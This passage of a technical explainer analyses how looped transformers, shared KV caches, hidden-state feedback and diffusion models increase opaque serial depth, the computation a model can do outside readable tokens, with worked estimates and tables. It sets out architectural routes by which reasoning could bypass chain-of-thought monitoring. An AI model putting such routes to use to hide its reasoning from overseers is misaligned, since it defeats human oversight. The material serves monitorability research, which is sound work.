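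Zhou and Lu's looped transformer performs L of these steps in L iterations and then writes one token. With L = 3, the text might show the machine's state after steps 6, 9 and 12, while steps 7, 8, 10 and 11 exist only in the activations.

The difficulty is that each iteration has its own compartment in the KV cache, so a symbol has to be in the right one when a later step uses it. Zhou and Lu choose the queue lengths to ensure this. In their example, L is 3 and a queue holds seven symbols. Each symbol reaches the front six steps after the machine adds it. Six is a multiple of L, so the iteration that reads the symbol has the same number as the one that stored it.

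The number of written tokens and the length of text the model must be able to look back over both fall by a factor of L. The number of block applications and the total amount of stored information stay the same. Zhou and Lu call the loop count "the exchange rate between the external trace and the internal computation".

The saving is limited because Zhou and Lu allow L to grow only as fast as the overhead in the original construction. That construction uses many tokens for each step of the Turing machine, since a symbol in the middle of a queue is not available until it reaches the front. For a Turing machine with 10,000 memory cells, one version of the original needs on the order of 100 tokens per step, and the looped version can reduce this to the order of one. In this construction, looping can remove the overhead, but the number of tokens still grows in proportion to the Turing machine's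 running time.

The construction also assumes that the input is already in the cache in the right arrangement, and doesn't count the computation needed to put it there. Its tokens are machine states, not words. Zhou and Lu ran no experiments and do not claim that training would find such a solution. They suspect that finding one would get harder as L grows, because ordinary training on text directly corrects only the states that appear as tokens, not the ones in between.

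Even so, the result shows what could happen to a trace if looping replaced only part of it. The model would still need its written tokens, but with L = 100 a reader would see only one state in a hundred, and the length of the text would no longer indicate how much serial work the model had done.

### A 10,000-token trace converted into loops

These figures are calculated, not measured. Suppose a transformer with 60 layers writes 10,000 tokens before it answers. Each token can depend on the one before it through all 60 layers, so the written steps allow a chain of up to 10,000 × 60 = 600,000 successive layers. Huginn with 32 iterations has 132 successive layers. To reach 600,000 in a single forward pass, it would need about 150,000 iterations of its four-layer block, nearly 4,700 times the average of 32 used in training. The smaller Ouro, which loops 24 layers, would need 25,000 iterations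 instead of four.

These models can also write tokens, so they don't have to fit the whole chain into one pass. At 132 layers per token, Huginn would need about 4,500 tokens to run 600,000 layers. The larger Ouro, at 192 layers per token, would need about 3,100. If a trace used all the depth it allowed, this much looping would shorten it by between a half and two-thirds.

This arithmetic assumes that a repeated layer is equal to a new one, although layers of different models can contain different amounts of serial work. Saunshi and colleagues' experiments on small models give that assumption some support. They trained models to add up to 32 three-digit numbers without writing any steps. With 32 numbers, a 12-layer model was always right, a single layer looped 12 times was right 99.6% of the time, and a single layer without looping was never right. On simple arithmetic problems laid out as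 a graph, one layer looped eight times matched an eight-layer model's accuracy of 73.2%.

The figure of 150,000 loops is still much too high as an estimate of what a task requires. It counts every token as a new step that depends on the one before and uses all 60 layers. Most tokens in a trace don't add a new dependent step. Many only finish a word or phrase, restate the question, or repeat a check. A model that tries three approaches to a problem also has to write them one after another, even if it could have worked on all three at once.

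To make the last point precise, Xu and Sato describe a calculation as a graph with one node for each intermediate result. In their constructions, the number of written steps grows with the number of nodes, while the number of loops grows only with the length of the longest path through the graph. If a calculation has 1,000 nodes but no path longer than 20, it needs on the order of 1,000 written steps or 20 loops. However, the looped version needs a bigger model, because its number of parameters also grows with the number of nodes.

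To see how much these assumptions matter, suppose that one token in 20 completes a new dependent step and that each step takes ten layers. Both numbers are invented. A 10,000-token trace then contains 500 dependent steps, which need 5,000 layers, or about 1,250 iterations of Huginn's block. That is less than a hundredth of the first estimate, but still 39 times Huginn's usual 32 iterations. On the same assumptions, 132 layers are enough for 13 dependent steps, so Huginn could replace a written trace of about 260 tokens but not one of 10,000.

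## Counting the serial depth between two tokens

A layer is a poor unit for comparing models because designers decide what goes into one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask whether a normalisation step, which rescales the numbers passing through the network, should count as a layer, and whether an attention layer should count for more than a plain matrix multiplication. They count 169 serial operations in a typical layer of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and 68 of these come from the normalisation steps around attention and the feed-forward step. A model with the same number of simpler layers would do less serial work.

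In March 2026 they proposed counting elementary operations instead. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through an intermediate result that people can read.

### How the count works

The definition uses circuits whose wires carry numbers instead of single bits. It allows two kinds of gate:

- A gate can combine two numbers by an associative operation, such as adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. (An operation is associative if the grouping doesn't affect the result.)
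- A gate can apply a function to one number, provided the function is piecewise analytic, which roughly means that it consists of smooth pieces. This covers square roots, exponentials and ReLU, a common function in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero.

All numbers have the same fixed precision, and each gate on a path counts as one level of depth. Adding 1,000 numbers therefore takes ten levels, using a balanced tree like the one for composing permutations.

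Many different circuits can compute the same function *f*, and the definition uses the shallowest:

depth(*f*) = the minimum, over all allowed circuits for *f*, of the longest path from input to output

As before, an allowed circuit's size can grow only polynomially, here with the number of parameters in the network.

Next, we mark the readable points, or nodes, in the computation. In an ordinary language model, these are the prompt tokens and every token the model writes. For each readable node, we find the depth of the calculation that produced it, stopping wherever a path reaches another readable node. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths.

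For a transformer that reasons in ordinary text, no such path is longer than one forward pass. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning barely increases the opaque serial depth, because each token ends the path. The last token has the longest path because its attention sums over the most earlier tokens. If a model passed an unreadable state from token to token, the path would continue through later passes and grow with the text.

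### A network that can be counted by hand

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input number, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output number.

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes two levels.
2. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies the four results by weights, all at the same time (one level), adds the four products in pairs (two levels) and applies ReLU (one level). This takes four levels.
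3. The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (one level) and adds the products (two levels), which takes three.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Making the network much wider adds little depth. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum would need ten levels instead of two, and the total would be 25.

Nine is an upper bound, and the exact depth under these rules is 1. The network turns one number into one number using only ReLU, so its output is a series of straight-line pieces, and a single gate of the second kind can compute any such function. This shortcut works only for networks with a single input, and nobody has a practical way to find every shortcut that a large network might allow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count the longest path through the network more or less as its designers wrote it, so the true depth could be lower than their figure but not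 higher.

### The bounds for Gemma 3

In a typical layer of Gemma 3 1B, attention takes 71 levels, the feed-forward step 28, four normalisation steps 17 each, and two additions one each, for a total of 169. The model has 22 layers of this kind, in which each token attends to a window of 512 tokens. In the other four, attention covers the whole text. At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the sums are longer and each of these layers takes 181 levels. Looking up the input token and producing the prediction add 48 more:

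22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

Doubling the text length adds two levels in each of the four whole-text layers, or eight in all. Text length therefore has little effect on the depth, though it greatly affects the total amount of computation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that reads a model's code and counts the levels automatically. Its bounds are about 28% higher because it misses some ways of shortening a path, but it runs in seconds, while checking a new architecture by hand can take hours.

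| Model | Layers | Upper bound by hand | Upper bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

They also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model had 91 billion parameters and used about 11 billion per token. The program's bound for it was 4,096, well under half the bound for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token.

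Experts run in parallel, so adding more of them makes a model bigger without lengthening any path. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts, because the test model has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48. The difference in layers accounts for a factor of 1.7 out of a total of about 2.75. Some of the rest probably comes from other design differences, such as Gemma's extra normalisation.

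### NLS depth and the choice of what is readable

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own version of the measure in September 2026. Sheffield and colleagues presented it again in their November paper, with the same formula and main finding. They call the measure NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. It differs from the DeepMind measure in what counts as readable and in what a gate can do.

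Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two ways to judge whether a node is readable, though neither gives a sharp boundary. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what the node contains. The other is to look at whether training shaped the node mainly to imitate human text or to serve other goals.

Sheffield and colleagues draw the boundary according to how the model was designed and trained. Pretraining must have taught the model to produce material humans can understand at the node, which can include code or images as well as prose. The model's outputs there must be limited to tokens that got their meaning from that training. Developers must not have modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data, such as a code for its own activations. They also rule out training that backpropagates gradients through the token as if it were continuous.

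These rules let a developer work out the NLS depth before training starts. But they count a chain of thought as readable even if reinforcement learning later makes it unintelligible. Sheffield and colleagues accept this deliberately, and want developers to measure legibility separately. A low NLS depth therefore means the model has to send long computations through tokens that started out as ordinary language, though people may no longer be able to understand them.

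The two papers can also give different depths for the same model, and counting gates more carefully would not resolve the difference. In some experimental systems, the model's next input is a weighted mixture of several possible tokens instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the mixture readable, partly because only a few of the possibilities seem to matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such mixtures in pretraining. Over 1,000 reasoning steps, they would therefore count about 1,000 times the depth of one forward pass, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the depth of a single pass.

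### What the different gates do to the numbers

A gate in Sheffield and colleagues' version can compute any function from two 32-bit values to one, so it can do several simple operations at once. They also replace the polynomial size limit with a fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ gates, because a polynomial limit describes how circuits grow across a family of growing networks and they wanted a definition that applies to a single network.

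Their upper bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the DeepMind figure of 4,490 for the same model. They shorten the path in three ways:

- Gemma's activations use 16 bits each, so one 32-bit value can hold two of them. The first level of a sum can then combine four numbers instead of two.
- One gate can multiply two activations by their weights, add the results and apply ReLU. The weights are fixed after training, so they don't count as inputs.
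- Much of the normalisation can run alongside other work. It divides every number in a vector by the same amount, so the circuit can begin the next matrix multiplication while it is still computing that amount, and divide afterwards.

The DeepMind rules would also allow the last of these, so part of the gap comes from a more thorough search for shortcuts. We can't conclude that one model is deeper than another by comparing a DeepMind bound for the first with a Redwood bound for the second. For models with secret designs, Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same counting method for both.

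They also give a formula for a standard transformer, which avoids tracing the whole circuit:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers the model holds for each token), and S is the length of the text in tokens. Most of the depth comes from sums:

- Three sums over the width, two in attention and one in the feed-forward step, contribute 3⌈log₂ d⌉.
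- The second feed-forward sum runs over 4d numbers, which contributes ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 2.
- Comparing a token with an earlier one needs a sum over about 128 numbers, which contributes 7.
- Blending information from all earlier tokens contributes ⌈log₂ S⌉.
- The remaining operations contribute about 8.

The formula assumes that attention covers the whole text and that the feed-forward step is four times as wide as the rest of the model. Gemma 3 1B doesn't meet these assumptions exactly, but at its maximum length the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed figure of 1,954.

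### How deep ordinary models are

Sheffield and colleagues found no open chain-of-thought model with an NLS depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has also grown slowly. Across open models, it rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. From this and the historical growth in training compute, they estimate that depth would grow about 1.22-fold a year, doubling every three to four years.

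DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one of the deepest open models Sheffield and colleagues counted, but they call its high serial depth a flaw in their definition. Each of the model's 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. Each run adds 100 levels to the path, for a total of 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200. But a run works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it couldn't hold any hidden planning.

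If we ignore these procedures, the longest remaining path is only 25% shorter, probably because the ordinary work of each layer runs alongside them and takes nearly as long. Larger gates are one possible fix. Two 256-bit inputs can hold exactly sixteen 32-bit numbers, so a single gate could do the whole rescaling. The definition would then have to treat the model's weights as inputs, because otherwise a single gate could also replace large parts of the learned network. Sheffield and colleagues also suggest weighting each path by how much computation it contains, but they have not worked out how.

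Kimi-K3 also has an unusually high depth per layer, because some of its attention layers, unlike ordinary ones, keep a running summary of the text. Sheffield and colleagues think this extra depth is somewhat concerning, though less so than the same depth from ordinary layers. The figure of 17,000 covers both models, so the limit for plainer transformers is probably lower.

### Applying the formula to looped models

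In a looped model, L in the formula is the effective depth, which counts every repeat of a layer. Huginn's width of 5,280 is between 2¹² and 2¹³, so its base-2 logarithm rounds up to 13. With a text of 4,096 tokens, each layer has a serial depth of 4 × 13 + 12 + 17 = 81.

Zhu and colleagues report that both versions of Ouro have a width of 2,048. The base-2 logarithm of 2,048 is 11, so each layer has a depth of 73 at the same text length.

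The following depths are rounded calculations from the formula, not published measurements. All assume a text of 4,096 tokens. The layer counts and widths for Gemma come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

| Model | Loop count | Layers in succession | Width | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 26 | 1,152 | 1,900 |
| Gemma 3 4B | none | 34 | 2,560 | 2,600 |
| Gemma 3 12B | none | 48 | 3,840 | 3,700 |
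| Gemma 3 27B | none | 62 | 5,376 | 5,000 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | 96 | 2,048 | 7,000 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 4 | 192 | 2,048 | 14,000 |
| Huginn | 1 | 8 | 5,280 | 650 |
| Huginn | 32 | 132 | 5,280 | 10,700 |
| Huginn | 256 | 1,028 | 5,280 | 83,000 |

At their usual loop counts, all three looped models have a serial depth below 17,000, the limit Sheffield and colleagues give for open models. So looping has not given them a longer hidden chain than ordinary models can reach. But the larger Ouro is near the top of the range. A standard transformer as wide as Gemma 3 27B would need about 173 layers to match it. If the deepest entries in the range are unusual designs like Kimi-K3, the larger Ouro may already be deeper than any plain open transformer.

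The larger Ouro is also very deep for its size, with over five times the depth of Gemma 3 4B, which has more parameters. Ouro increases its depth fourfold by running the same layers four times. At the growth rate that Sheffield and colleagues estimate, an increase that large would take about seven years.

Looping doesn't always make a model very deep. The looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B has an effective depth of only 44 layers. For any width between 1,025 and 4,096, the formula gives it a serial depth between 3,200 and 3,400 at the same text length, less than Gemma 3 12B's.

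The estimates are rough, but the comparison doesn't depend much on the details. Lengthening the text from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens would add only five levels per layer, raising the larger Ouro's serial depth from about 14,000 to 15,000. The formula leaves out the step that combines Huginn's working state with the prompt at every iteration, but this adds less than 5% if it is a single matrix multiplication. However, the counts assume that the iterations don't share compartments in the KV cache.

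The loop count matters much more than any of this. By the formula, Huginn would pass the limit of 17,000 for open models at 52 iterations. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes benchmark runs with up to 50, which is about 16,500, just below the limit. Ouro's larger version would pass it with a fifth iteration. Geiping and colleagues describe Huginn's block as "unrolling to arbitrary depth at test-time", so its architecture doesn't cap its depth. At 256 iterations, Huginn would be nearly five times as deep as the limit.

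A single depth figure is therefore incomplete for a model with an adjustable loop count. Sheffield and colleagues think the most important figure is the highest depth used in practice. They would also like to know how often a model runs at different depths, and the greatest depth at which it still works well. The last figure would help show whether 83,000 is a realistic depth for Huginn or only a possible setting.

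### Available depth and used depth

Ouro's NLS depth of 14,000 is larger than the number of reasoning steps it can take before writing a token. Each of its layers has 73 levels, about 65 of which come from adding up long lists of numbers. A reasoning step that takes just one layer therefore uses 73 of the 14,000 levels.

Some of the depth may also go unused. The network from Huginn's failed training run ignored the state from the previous iteration. The formula gives it a depth of about 10,700 at 32 iterations, the same as the successful model, but an eight-layer circuit with a depth of about 650 could have made the same predictions. Since depth is defined by the shallowest circuit, the smaller figure is the better bound, although nobody could have predicted it from the architecture.

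Depth can also increase before a model has learned to use it. Ouro's developers made the larger version by doubling the smaller one's stack of layers and then continuing pretraining, according to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026). By the formula, the doubling raised the depth from about 7,000 to 14,000 before the additional training began.

Conversely, a model can learn to do more within the same depth. Sheffield and colleagues mention a training method that gradually moves written steps into the forward pass. The method leaves NLS depth unchanged, because the architecture and the kinds of token stay the same, but a reader sees less of the reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does lower perplexity, meaning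 better text prediction. Developers can lower perplexity by using more or better training data, without adding layers.

Greater depth also does not by itself make the written reasoning less informative. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that more loops reduced monitorability only on certain tasks in stress tests. In the standard test, the looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B had an average monitorability score of 81%, against 67% to 77% for the ordinary models. The models also differed in training data and ability, so the higher score can't be attributed to looping. Nanbeige has only 44 layers in succession, fewer than some ordinary models, so its score is weak evidence about a model that loops dozens of times.

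## Checking for hidden state carried from token to token

The larger Ouro's 192 layers limit its hidden reasoning only if a finished result can return to the first iteration only through text. If the result could go straight to the first iteration at the next token, that token would add another 192 layers to the same chain, and so would every token after it. After 100 tokens the chain could be 19,200 layers long, although the model would still run only 192 layers per token. To know how deep a looped model is, we therefore need to know both its loop count and what each token can read from earlier ones.

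### Where information can go in a standard looped model

Brown-Cohen and colleagues picture a model's computation as a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. A hidden path through a standard looped model can go up through the iterations or right through the KV cache, but not down. For example, iteration 3 at token 21 can read what iteration 3 stored at token 20, but iterations 1 and 2 at token 21 can't.

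Moving to a later token adds no depth, because the attention step that fetches the information is part of a layer that the path has to pass through anyway. A path that spreads its four iterations over 1,000 tokens passes through about as many layers as one that stays at a single token.

### Ten iterations and five cache slots

Keeping a separate compartment of the KV cache for every iteration takes a lot of memory. Geiping and colleagues describe a way to save some of it in Huginn. They fix the number of slots, k, and let iteration i read and write the slot whose number is the remainder when i is divided by k. With ten iterations and five slots, iterations 1 and 6 use the same slot, as do iterations 2 and 7, and so on up to 5 and 10. A result can then move down:

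1. At token 20, iteration 1 stores its keys and values in slot 1.
2. Later at the same token, iteration 6 overwrites them with its own.
3. At token 21, iteration 1 reads slot 1 for token 20 and gets the result of iteration 6.
4. Token 21 takes that result through five more iterations, and iteration 6 stores the outcome in slot 1, where iteration 1 can read it at token 22.

With separate compartments and ten iterations, Huginn has an effective depth of 44 layers. With five shared slots, each new token adds five iterations, or 20 layers, to the chain, so a chain through 1,000 generated tokens could be about 20,000 layers long. Capping the loop count wouldn't prevent this, because the chain grows even though no token gets more than ten iterations. Sheffield and colleagues also conclude that the depth of a model with this kind of sharing grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

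With r iterations and k slots, each token adds k × ⌊(r − 1)/k⌋ iterations to the hidden chain, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 32 iterations, that is 16 per token with 16 slots and 28 with four, so the setting that saves more memory also allows a longer hidden chain.

This path exists only when the model processes tokens one after another. Models usually process a prompt's tokens in parallel, so iteration 1 runs on all of them before iteration 6 runs on any. When iteration 1 reads slot 1, the slot still holds results from iteration 1. A longer prompt therefore wouldn't lengthen the chain, but generating more text would.

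### Whether looped models use the path

Huginn has two other optional features that can carry a late result to an early iteration. One lets the model stop looping early on easy tokens. This leaves gaps in the cache, so later tokens read the deepest entry available. If they did this only to fill gaps, information would still move from earlier iterations to later ones, for example from iteration 6 at one token to iteration 9 at the next. But Geiping and colleagues write that the model can attend to the latest entry from every previous token. If it can do so in the first iteration, that iteration can read a previous token's finished result.

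The other feature, a warm start, lets Huginn begin each token's working state from the previous token's final state instead of the usual random noise. The last iteration on one token then feeds directly into the first iteration on the next, so each token adds all of its loop's iterations to the chain of sequential computation.

Geiping and colleagues switched on all these features after training. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, Huginn got 5.86 with four shared slots, 5.63 with its standard settings and 5.56 with early stopping. So sharing doesn't seem to harm ordinary conversation. But the scores are poor evidence about serial depth, because conversation rarely needs a long chain of hidden steps.

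Huginn may not make much use of the extra depth. It processed its training texts in parallel, so results from late iterations were never available to early ones, and the model couldn't learn to use them there. But the warm start reduced the number of iterations it needed to settle by one or two on average, so it can evidently reuse some earlier work without being trained to. A more direct test would be to add filler tokens and see whether the model can then follow a longer chain of steps, which filler could make possible with shared slots but not with separate compartments.

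Ouro's developers also tried sharing cache entries across iterations. Whether this carries hidden state from token to token depends on which entries the model keeps. The first iteration can read finished results from earlier tokens if all four iterations read what the fourth one stored, but not if they all read what the first one stored.

People can turn on cache sharing without retraining a looped model, so the released weights alone don't determine whether it carries hidden state from token to token. Anyone judging the model has to check how the software that runs it manages the cache.

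### Feeding the final state back in

Coconut, an experimental system from Meta, is designed to reason in a continuous chain of thought, in which its final hidden state replaces a token as the next input. If people can't read those states, the opaque depth is the depth of one forward pass multiplied by the number of hidden steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the states are unreadable, since it might be possible to translate them into tokens.

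Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the written text and add a hidden channel beside it. Their model picks a token as usual, but the next input combines the token's embedding, *e*, with the previous final state, *h*:

input = (W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each number gets through. In this model, a token carries at most 17 bits, while *h* contains 1,536 numbers. The extra computation is less than 1% of a forward pass.

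Wang and colleagues say that the feedback doesn't increase the asymptotic serial depth. An ordinary transformer with L layers that writes T tokens already allows a chain of T × L layers, and theirs allows the same. This is right for total depth, but the opaque depth is very different, because the ordinary model's chain has to pass through a readable token after every L layers, while the new model's chain can pass through *h* instead.

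Wang and colleagues' model has 24 layers. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, one forward pass has a depth of about 1,800 at a text length of 8,192 tokens. Generating ten tokens would bring the depth to nearly 18,000, above the 17,000 limit for open chain-of-thought models, and generating 420 would bring it to about 750,000. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes the chain of thought harder to monitor, and they suggest using tools that read the hidden states directly.

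So far, the benefits are fairly modest. The models had a billion parameters and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a version trained on 200 billion tokens and tuned to follow instructions got 64.5% right without the feedback and 67.9% with it. An ordinary transformer trained on the same amount of text got 62.9%.

The feedback also often shortened the written reasoning, as we would expect if some of the reasoning had moved into the hidden state. But this effect was weaker after instruction tuning or when the prompt contained worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that such examples teach the model to write everything out, because they come from ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

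One engineering test suggests that the model used very little of its available depth. To resume an old conversation, the model has to rebuild its cache from the saved text. Doing this exactly takes one step per token. A faster method processes the whole text in parallel several times, each time giving every token the previous token's final state from the pass before. With three passes, a result can go through this feedback at most twice.

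On four written solutions averaging 420 tokens, three passes reproduced the stored keys and values with an error of about 1.2%. Most of that error came from rounding, since it was still about 1% when Wang and colleagues supplied the true hidden states. The most likely next token matched at 99.88% of positions, or all but about two of 1,680. Three passes run 72 layers in succession, but they nearly reproduced a computation that could have contained a hidden chain of 10,000 layers.

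The model had the written solutions in every pass, and they probably contained most of the results that later steps needed. Training never used more than three passes, so the model had no practice with longer hidden chains. The test doesn't show what a larger model would learn if developers rewarded it for solving harder problems with the feedback switched on. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the design by also passing on the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward steps from the previous token.

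### Recurrent layers that stay in place

Some models replace part of their attention with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text and update it at each token. Each summary stays in its own layer, so information still can't move to a lower layer. But each update may depend on the one before, so moving from one token to the next now adds depth. A path can take L steps up through the layers and T steps across the tokens, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the depth as proportional to (L + T) × log D, where D is the model's width. For a text of a million tokens, nearly all of the depth comes from T.

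Kimi-K3's recurrent layers avoid most of this growth. At each token, the layer multiplies the old summary by one matrix and adds another, and both matrices depend only on the layer's input at that token. We can therefore combine the updates for tokens 501 to 1,000 without knowing the summary at token 500, just as we can combine the second half of a list of permutations before the first. Combining the updates in pairs, as in a balanced tree, takes 20 rounds for a million tokens. If the matrices have 128 rows and columns, each round takes about eight levels, so each layer needs about 160 levels instead of a million successive updates. Sheffield and colleagues call the increase in depth moderate for this reason, even though such models normally run one token at a time.

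The table leaves out constant factors. L is the number of layers run one after another in one forward pass, T is the number of tokens, and D is the width.

| Design | Lowest point a hidden result can reach at the next token | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, or looped with separate caches | The layer above the one that produced it | L × (log T + log D) |
| Looped r times with k shared cache slots | An earlier iteration | One forward pass, plus k × ⌊(r − 1)/k⌋ iterations for each further generated token |
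| Coconut | The first layer | One forward pass × number of hidden steps |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | The first layer | One forward pass × number of generated tokens |
| Recurrent layers in general | The same layer | (L + T) × log D |
| Recurrent layers like Kimi-K3's | The same layer | L × log D × log T |

### How much depends on what counts as readable

You have to decide which intermediate results people can read before using any of these formulas. For DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, that decision changes the depth by a factor of 26.

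DiffusionGemma generates text by diffusion, starting with a block of random tokens and revising the whole block at each of up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of token embeddings weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. The tokens are readable, but the average can represent several candidate words at once.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, used DeepMind's program to calculate the depth both ways. Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary model DiffusionGemma is based on, has a depth of at most 21,235. If the averages are unreadable, DiffusionGemma's longest hidden path runs through all 48 steps and the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times Gemma 4's. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, though, so the ratio would normally be about seven to ten. If the averages are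 readable, the path ends at every step and the bound is 23,571, only 1.1 times Gemma 4's. We can't compare these figures with the 17,000 limit because the program counts differently from Redwood's method.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the averages contain anything people couldn't read. They cut each average down to its eight most likely tokens, or to the tokens with a probability above 3%, and the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science questions. On 800 chat prompts, most of the tokens above the threshold were the word that ended up in that position, a similar word or a word from a nearby position. The lists of eight contained more unrelated tokens, apparently because the model often gave its first choice so much of the probability that the others were arbitrary.

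Sheffield and colleagues still count DiffusionGemma as very deep, as they do other models that reason in mixtures of tokens. They also expect this kind of interpretation to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues warn that a lot of reinforcement learning on final answers could make the hidden states harder to interpret. The lower figure seems to describe the current DiffusionGemma better, at least on tasks like those tested, while the higher one shows how much hidden work the same design could allow after different training.

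The lower kind of figure is harder to justify for a looped model that shares its cache, such as Huginn, than for DiffusionGemma. DiffusionGemma passes only a mixture of token embeddings between steps, which is fairly easy to translate back into words. The keys and values in Huginn's cache aren't restricted in this way, so someone would first have to show that people can read them.

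## Testing answers with written reasoning switched off

To find out how much of its serial depth a trained model uses, researchers can make it answer immediately, without writing any steps, and vary the loop count. If loops can replace a chain of thought, extra loops should barely change accuracy on questions with one or two steps but raise it substantially on questions with many. They should also let the model follow longer chains than it could before. A higher average score is weaker evidence, because extra loops could improve answers for reasons unrelated to long chains.

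### Small models on tasks of known length

The clearest positive results come from small models, each trained on one task. For example, Saunshi and colleagues trained a single looped layer to add 32 numbers.

They also tested p-hop, a task in which a model reads 256 letters and jumps backwards through them. Suppose the text is *c b d a c d a*. The last letter is *a*, and the letter after the previous *a* is *c*, so one hop leads to that *c*. The letter after the previous *c* is *b*, so two hops lead to *b*. The models had to find the letter reached after 16 or 32 hops. The alphabet had four letters, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

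With 32 hops, a single layer answered correctly 49% of the time when it ran once and 99.5% when it ran six times, while six separate layers reached 99.6%. The task requires far fewer than 32 serial steps, so a model doesn't need a layer for each hop. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the number of loops needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of hops, and their construction takes seven loops for 32 hops.

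The arithmetic problems are laid out as a graph in which the longest chain of dependent steps is four. A one-layer model solved 25% of them with one loop, 52% with two, 70% with four and 73% with eight, the same as the eight-layer model. This is roughly what we would expect if accuracy rises until the loops cover the four steps and then levels off. Since it levels off well below 100%, something other than depth probably caused the remaining mistakes.

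Zhu and colleagues ran a harder arithmetic test while developing Ouro. The model reads an expression such as + × a b c, which means (a × b) + c, and must immediately give the remainder when the result is divided by 23. They trained models on expressions of up to 10, 16 or 24 operations and tested them at the maximum length. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

| Layers × loops | Layers in succession | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
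|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1 | 2 | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 × 6 | 12 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 × 1 | 3 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 × 4 | 12 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 × 1 | 6 | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 × 2 | 12 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 × 1 | 12 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

For the three-layer models, looping added about 22 percentage points with 10 operations, 66 with 16 and 81 with 24. The longer the expression, the more the loops helped, which suggests that the model was using them to work through it. (The operations form a tree, and separate branches can run at the same time, so an expression with 24 operations can need fewer than 24 successive steps.)

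Depth is only part of the explanation, however. Four of the models run 12 layers in succession, yet their scores with 24 operations range from 35% to 92%. Reusing a small block seems to make the method easier to learn, perhaps because the model has to learn each kind of operation only once. A low score without written steps therefore doesn't prove that a task needs more depth than the model has.

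Zhu and colleagues also trained six-layer models on invented facts about people, such as who taught whom, and asked questions that chained three facts together. Models with two or four loops needed fewer example questions to learn the task than models with one. When trained on 120,000 different questions (15% of all possible ones), the models with more loops learned faster and finished with higher accuracy. The experiment shows that looping makes a three-fact chain easier to learn, but it doesn't show whether more loops allow longer chains, because every question had the same length of chain.

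### Longer chains than in training

The experiments so far trained a separate model for each loop count. They didn't test raising a finished model's loop count after training, which is what it would need to handle harder questions. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small looped models trained from scratch. With more loops, the models could answer questions that chained together more facts than any in their training, which ordinary transformers struggled to do. But too many loops made the answers worse, a problem the paper calls overthinking, and this limited how long the chains could get.

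Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined where such models fail. They counted the steps in a question separately from the loops, because a loop updates every position in the text at once and need not correspond to one step. Both of their models had three shared layers. One was a re-read loop whose loop count always matched the input length, and the other was a carry loop trained with random loop counts. The models also differed in other ways, such as their normalisation, so the results don't show which kind of loop is better.

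Each question gave a starting value and a list of operations, and the models learned only from the final answer. In one task, the starting value was an item in a network of facts, and each operation was a relation to follow to the next item. The training inputs had at most 12 tokens, enough for a starting value and 11 operations.

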